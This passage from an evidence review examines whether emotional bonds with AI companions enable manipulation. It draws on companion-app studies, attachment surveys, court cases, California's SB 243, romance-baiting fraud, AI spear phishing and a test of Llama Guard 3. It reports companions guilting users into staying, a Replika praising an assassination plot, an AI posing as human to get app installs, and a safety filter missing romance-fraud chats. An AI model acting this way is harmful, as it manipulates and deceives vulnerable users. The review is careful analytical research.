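*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a second paper on the same group, follows the relationships from beginning to end. Seven of the 16 participants had broken up with their companion, and five of the seven later returned. One said she couldn't stay away for even a few days and compared it to taking drugs.

These returns are weaker evidence of manipulation than they seem. The participants who explained why they went back mostly said they were lonely, and one thought he would need his companions less if he had a more active social life. The same people might have gone back to a companion that never asked anyone to stay. Other relationships ended without much trouble once people no longer needed them. One man lost interest after his exams, and a woman who had turned to AI after a breakup deleted the app about two months later, when she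 was spending more time with friends.

Most participants thought the relationship had been good for them. They described feeling understood, becoming more confident and learning to communicate better, although some also lost interest in dating people. A companion can benefit a user while manipulating her, just as a friend can who uses guilt to get their way. The benefits give her a sensible reason to stay, which makes it harder to tell how much guilt influences her decision.

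The study can show that these things happen, but not how often. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships. Participants chose which chats to share, and the researchers prompted them for conversations with tension. The study had no comparison group.

### Attachment and trust in surveys

Surveys cover many more people and can measure whether those who feel attached to an AI also trust it and use it more. *Seeking With Sentiment* (Zhang and Sreepada, 2026) surveyed 900 US adults who used generative AI at least twice a week. Most were not very attached to the AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, attachment averaged 2.73 and trust averaged 4.42.

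People who felt more attached trusted AI more, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, politics and several other differences. They also used it more to look for information. The link was strongest for personal advice, followed by politics, health and science. This order roughly fits the idea that a bond matters most where there is no agreed answer to look up.

The survey only partly supports the hope that people who understand AI are less swayed by their feelings for it. The table shows how much each outcome rose, on a seven-point scale, for each additional point of attachment. It compares people with low AI literacy (one standard deviation below average) and high AI literacy (one above). The figures for use exclude any effect that runs through trust.

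| Outcome | Low AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Use for health information | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.16 |
| Use for political information | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Among people with higher AI literacy, attachment was less closely tied to trust but more closely tied to asking AI about health and politics. Zhang and Sreepada suggest that people who know little about AI may hesitate to use it for complicated subjects, however they feel about it. People also rated their own skills in the literacy questionnaire, so their scores may partly reflect confidence.

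Attachment was more strongly associated with trust among people who saw AI as risky than among those who didn't. The researchers think a bond may override people's concerns. Alternatively, wary people may trust AI very little unless something makes them like it, while relaxed users trust it anyway, so attachment adds less to their trust.

None of this shows that attached people are easier to persuade. Someone can ask a chatbot about a candidate every day and still doubt much of what it says. But the link between attachment and more frequent use fits the idea that a bond gives a chatbot more chances to persuade.

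### Which came first

Even the link between attachment and use could exist because use leads to attachment. Suppose a man starts asking ChatGPT about his migraines because it is quicker than waiting for an appointment. The answers help, so he comes to trust it, and after six months he has grown fond of it. In a survey he would look just like someone whose affection had led him to ask for medical advice. Zhang and Sreepada acknowledge that reverse causation is possible. They surveyed each person only once, so they can't tell whether attachment or use came first.

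Self-selection is a separate problem, because people who form bonds with AI already differed from other people before the bond formed. Many of the 16 young adults in Chen and Hiniker's study were lonely or had little family support before the relationship began. One man said his mother was emotionally abusive and he could turn only to his companion. He might rely heavily on its advice because he is attached to it, or because he has nobody else to ask.

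There are signs of the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit forums about AI companions from 2022 and 2023, along with more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations posted there. Compared with members of forums about human relationships, members of the companion forums tended to be younger, were more often male, and leaned more toward unhealthy ways of coping, such as withdrawing from other people. The researchers inferred this from the other forums that members used and did not assess anyone individually. Users may also have chosen their most dramatic conversations to post.

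*How AI Companionship Develops* tried to work out the order of events with more elaborate statistics. Its first part surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI. In the proposed sequence, users first see the AI as able to think, plan and act, then feel they have a relationship with it, then talk to it more and tell it more, and finally become attached or dependent. The researchers tested 840 versions of this sequence with different combinations of questionnaire scores, and nearly all were statistically significant.

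The many positive results are weaker evidence than they seem. If people who like their companion rate it highly on every question, almost any chain of those questions will appear to fit. When the researchers swapped the two middle steps, about half of the versions stopped being significant, which slightly favours the order they proposed. But all the answers came from one survey, so reordering them can't show what happened first.

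The second part followed 110 of these users, who talked to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks, though only 84 completed the fourth week. From the start, people who saw more of a mind in their own companion, or felt closer to it, tended to respond to the plain chatbot in the same way. Some people may be inclined to bond with chatbots, which would be self-selection again. Or a bond with one AI may carry over to the next, in which case companion users would already feel some attachment to a new chatbot. The researchers had also told the plain chatbot that it was "an AI companion", so it was not entirely neutral.

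The month-long UK experiment avoided both problems by randomly assigning how friendly the AI was, and it found only modest effects on separation distress and reliance. Surveys may therefore overstate how much a bond adds to people's reliance on AI, although many companion users have had far longer than a month to form one.

### Cases that reached a court

Evidence about the most serious harm has to come from real cases, but private chats are hard to obtain. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that a team at Carnegie Mellon University has turned to court documents instead. These documents can show how a relationship changed over months. They are also biased, because a complaint gives one side's account and people rarely sue over a relationship that did them no harm.

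The best-known civil case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to Character.AI personas, especially one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that its product had made him emotionally dependent, drawn him into sexual conversations and failed to respond properly when he mentioned suicide.

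In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a lawsuit, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused his death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several similar ones, so no trial will decide what role the bond played in his death.

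Jaswant Singh Chail's Replika companion praised his plan to kill the Queen. In October 2023 a judge in London sentenced him to nine years, but also found that he had lost touch with reality and become psychotic. Someone in that state might have acted without any encouragement, or might have been unusually open to it.

In both cases a bond came before the harm, but that doesn't show that the harm depended on the bond. A person in crisis may turn to a companion because of the crisis. The companion can still make matters worse by agreeing with a dangerous plan or by taking the place of someone who would have sought help. An unfamiliar chatbot could also agree with a dangerous plan, but it is less likely to be the only one the person confides in.

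### California's companion chatbot law

California responded to such cases with Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing humanlike features and sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions.

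The law exempts bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. It also exempts video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

The definition depends on what the system can do, so nobody has to prove that a particular user is attached, and how the company advertises its product doesn't matter. It could cover a general-purpose assistant that remembers its users and chats with them about their lives, which makes sense given how many of the 16 young adults had developed romantic feelings for one.

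Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referring users to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue.

An earlier draft of the bill would also have required operators to limit unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed this requirement. The law therefore allows an AI companion to beg an adult not to log off, as long as she knows it is an AI.

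## Romance fraud and fraud without a relationship

Volunteers in AI experiments risk a few pounds at most, while fraud victims can lose their savings. Some criminals spend months becoming a victim's friend or lover before they mention money. Others phone strangers and pretend to be the police. Victims also lose large sums to these callers, so people can make large sacrifices without feeling close to the person asking.

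A more cautious hypothesis is that a bond matters more as requests get larger. An unfamiliar AI can persuade people to make small donations to charity, and many people will click on a stranger's link, but people may need to feel affection before they will send money repeatedly. Most of the evidence on large losses concerns human criminals, so it shows what manipulation can achieve with and without a bond but is less informative about AI.

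### Inside romance-baiting operations

In romance-baiting, criminals build a romance or friendship with someone by text message and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from such operations in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking.

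In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on contacting victims and gaining their trust. The remaining 13 percent took the victims' money, laundered it, or managed the operation and its technology. Building trust took weeks or months. One victim had long refused to invest because it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for causing any discomfort and talked about a future together in the same city, and the victim gradually gave in.

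The staffing suggests criminals think a bond is profitable, but it doesn't show that they need one. The figure comes from one division and includes people who only sent opening messages to large numbers of strangers. Forced labour is also cheap, so managers can afford months of conversation even if it only modestly improves the chances of a successful fraud.

The operators also choose their victims. They drop people who have little money, keep expressing doubts or fail to form a rapport. The people who remain are probably richer, lonelier and more trusting than average, and might have lost a lot to other kinds of fraud too. Surveys of companion app users have a similar selection problem, though those users select themselves.

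Once a victim trusts the character, the workers who built that trust usually hand the conversation to senior specialists, who ask for the money. The victim feels affection for a character that several people can play, and an AI could presumably play it too.

All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onward said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. They mainly used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. None described an AI that handled the whole trust-building stage by itself.

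### A week with a human and an AI

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could build such trust. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Twenty-two of the 32 who enrolled completed it.

Each participant texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person the researchers had trained, and the other was an AI posing as a person. The conversations were friendly but not romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

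Participants felt significantly more connected to the AI than to their human partners and gave it higher ratings for emotional trust, which included feeling able to confide in it. They did not rate it significantly more reliable. The AI persuaded ten of the 22 participants (46 percent) to install its app, while the human partners persuaded four (18 percent).

Participants described the AI as a good listener and pleasant company, and one called the conversations "almost addictive". They sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages, so its advantage may have come partly from being more available than the human partners, who were university employees chatting as part of their jobs.

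### What the experiment leaves open

Nobody in the experiment received the request from a stranger, so it has two versions of the "bond" row from the invented drinks-tax experiment and no "no bond" row. A week of friendship with the AI added very little if 40 percent of people would have installed the app for someone they had just met, but a great deal if only 5 percent would have.

The higher figure is plausible because both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team. Some participants may have installed an app just because they trusted the university or wanted to help with the study.

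The apps also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that its character claimed to have helped improve. Participants may have wanted to do a friend a favour, which would be influence through a bond, or they may just have found a productivity app more useful.

Gressel and colleagues give no p-value for the difference in installations. Because each participant answered both requests, whether the difference is statistically significant depends on how many people installed both apps. An exact McNemar test, which is designed for paired answers, gives p = 0.03 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If only three of them did, it gives p = 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

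Participants also believed the AI was human, although some had moments of doubt. After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one, though hindsight may have helped. People who know they are talking to an AI may form a weaker bond, as the German students did when researchers told them their partner was an AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence about AI-run romance fraud than about companion apps.

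The study also doesn't show that AI builds trust better than professional criminals do. The human partners had six hours of training, while real scammers may have months of practice and face threats if they miss their targets.

### Fraud by email

Scammers send phishing emails to get people to click a harmful link or reveal information such as a password. In spear phishing, they tailor the email to its recipient. Neither requires the recipient to have a relationship with the sender, and both can be over in a minute.

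*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails on 101 people. An ordinary phishing email got 12 percent of its recipients to click. Emails written by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got 54 percent, and AI emails with some human help got 56 percent.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday life. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they had a reason to expect messages from senders they didn't know. The groups were also small, with only about 25 people in each.

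*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with about 7,700 employees of a German university. Ten percent clicked on a personalised AI email, compared with about 4 percent for generic emails. Personalised emails that a researcher wrote by hand had a click rate of 24 percent, although only 99 of them arrived. The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates.

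Only people with some public information online could receive a personalised email, while most generic emails went to people without any. In smaller comparison groups of people with such information, between 3.3 and 7.6 percent clicked on a generic email. The main figures may therefore overstate the effect of personalisation. Having more information about a person didn't make personalised emails more effective, since people with the most public information were the least likely to click on one.

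The personalised AI emails cost about 3 cents each, and the handwritten ones took seven minutes. A week of conversation costs far more. The 54 percent who clicked should not be compared with the 46 percent who installed an app, because the participants, settings and requests all differed. The email studies do show that an AI can get some people to take a small risk without any conversation.

### Borrowing an existing relationship

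A fraudster can also pretend to be someone the victim already knows. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test in which university employees received AI-written emails, with roughly 1,500 recipients for each type of email. Some emails appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor. The test measured how many people clicked and how many went on to enter data, which is riskier than clicking.

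| Type of email | Clicked | Entered data | Share of clickers who entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phishing topic | 4.8% | 0.9% | 19% |
| Timely topic | 10.3% | 4.2% | 41% |
| From a supervisor | 21.3% | 11.1% | 52% |

About four times as many people clicked in response to the supervisor email as to the common one, and about twelve times as many entered data. We would expect this pattern if a relationship matters more for larger requests.

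But employees may obey a supervisor without affection, because refusing could have consequences at work. Among people who clicked, a much larger share entered data after the timely email than after the common one, and the timely email didn't rely on the supervisor relationship. A believable reason for the request may matter as much as who seems to be making it. An AI that uses an existing relationship in this way doesn't have to take time to build one.

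### Large losses to strangers

People can lose large sums to someone they have never met. In fraud reports to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), combined losses among people aged 60 and over who lost more than $100,000 to criminals posing as businesses or government agencies rose from $55 million in 2020 to $445 million in 2024. The criminals typically invented an urgent problem and told people to move their money to keep it safe. Some victims emptied their bank accounts and retirement savings, according to the FTC.

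Manipulation can therefore cost people their savings without an emotional bond, at least when the manipulator is human. Fear, together with trust in an institution, can be enough.

Victims of romance fraud do not always lose more than victims of fraud without a relationship. In Singapore, people who fell for fake government officials in the first half of 2025 lost S$71,842 on average, compared with S$27,920 for victims of love scams, according to scam.sg's *Mid-Year Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. Fake officials took S$242.9 million over the full year, The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports, and most of these cases involved phone calls.

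The American figures are less clear. Dividing losses by complaints in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives an average loss per complaint of about $40,100 for romance fraud, $44,700 for fake technical support and $24,600 for government impersonation. The average for business email compromise, in which criminals use or imitate business email accounts to redirect payments, is $123,000, but companies routinely make larger payments than individuals do.

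The median is a better measure of a typical loss than the average, which a few very large losses can raise a lot. In FTC data for the first nine months of 2025, summarised in NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026), 61 percent of people who reported a romance scam had lost money, with a median loss of about $2,050. For imposter scams as a whole, about one in five had lost money and the median loss was $700, according to Quartz (2026).

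These percentages are not success rates, because nobody knows how many people the criminals approached in either case. Many people report a fake text about an unpaid road toll without having believed it, while someone who reports a romance scam has often been through a long relationship first. The medians suggest that a typical romance victim loses more than a typical imposter victim, though some impersonators take far larger sums.

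### One large payment or many small ones

British banks record how many payments each victim made, so large payments can be distinguished from repeated ones. The table uses the 2025 figures for personal accounts in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), with averages calculated from the report's totals.

| Type of fraud | Payments per case | Loss per case | Loss per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
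| Romance | 9.7 | £6,100 | £630 |
| Fake police or bank staff | 3.2 | £8,800 | £2,700 |
| Other impersonation | 1.7 | £1,800 | £1,100 |
| Investment | 3.8 | £14,000 | £3,700 |
| Goods that never arrive | 1.5 | £600 | £400 |

Romance victims made three times as many payments as people who believed they were dealing with the police or their bank, but lost less overall. So the British figures support the hypothesis much better on repeated sacrifices than on large ones.

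This pattern has a plausible explanation. Someone who fears that a thief is emptying their account may move everything at once, but the fear should fade when they speak to their real bank. A fraudster can give a person in love a new reason to pay every month, such as a visa problem, a hospital bill or a missed flight. Someone who has already paid several times may also find it painful to admit that the relationship was false.

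However, the number of payments reflects how often the criminals choose to ask, as well as how willing the victims are to pay. UK Finance says that romance scammers usually start with smaller amounts, whereas a fake bank employee has to get the money before the victim checks the story.

The way people pay also seems to matter. Since 2020, the average number of payments per case has risen by about 70 percent for both romance fraud and fraud by people posing as police or bank staff. Both kinds of criminal are unlikely to have improved equally at getting people to pay again. Banks' payment limits and warnings, for instance, might have led criminals to split the same sum into smaller transfers.

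A bigger problem is that the official categories don't separate fraud with a bond from fraud without one. UK Finance says romance fraud usually involves a request for help with an invented problem. Romance-baiting ends in a fake investment, so banks may record it as investment fraud, which has much higher losses per case. The FBI describes cryptocurrency investment fraud as a long-term scam that can begin on a dating app, and it counted $7.2 billion in losses from it in 2025. Some victims believed they were investing with a romantic partner, while others had answered an advertisement or joined an investment group.

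If many of the largest investment losses followed a romance, the official figures for romance fraud greatly understate the effect of an emotional bond. A bond might then increase the size of losses as well as the number of payments. To find out, investigators would have to record whether each investment victim had a personal relationship with the scammer and how long it lasted.

Even that would not show what the bond added, because criminals choose whom to befriend. The month-long UK experiment avoids this problem because it assigned people at random. Its weekly donation requests could show whether a bond makes people more willing to give repeatedly, though only with a few pounds at stake.

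### The cost of building a bond

Romance fraud requires weeks or months of somebody's time, which limits how many victims each worker can pursue. An AI could greatly reduce the time workers spend on each victim. Criminals could then befriend people who aren't rich enough to justify months of human attention, so romance fraud could grow even if an AI's friendship were no more persuasive than a human's.

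Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. The researchers expect this to change as AI prices fall and police put more pressure on the compounds. They expect people to keep handling the final request for money, since the operations entrust it only to their most skilled staff.

Software also has difficulty recognising a friendly conversation as fraud. Gressel and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, on 500 AI-generated conversations, half of them tax scams and half romance baiting. It flagged 97.6 percent of the tax scams but only 2 percent of the romance-baiting conversations, and those flags were for innocuous messages. The romance conversations were harder to detect because they ended before anyone asked for money, but a real victim may already be attached by that point.

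Official statistics don't yet show how much romance fraud uses AI. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with total losses of $893 million. Security Point Break (2026) reports that investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this and romance fraud for just over $19 million. These figures depend on victims or investigators noticing the AI. A victim whose scammer translated messages with ChatGPT would have little reason to mention it, and most participants in the seven-day experiment thought their AI partner was a person until the researchers told them otherwise.
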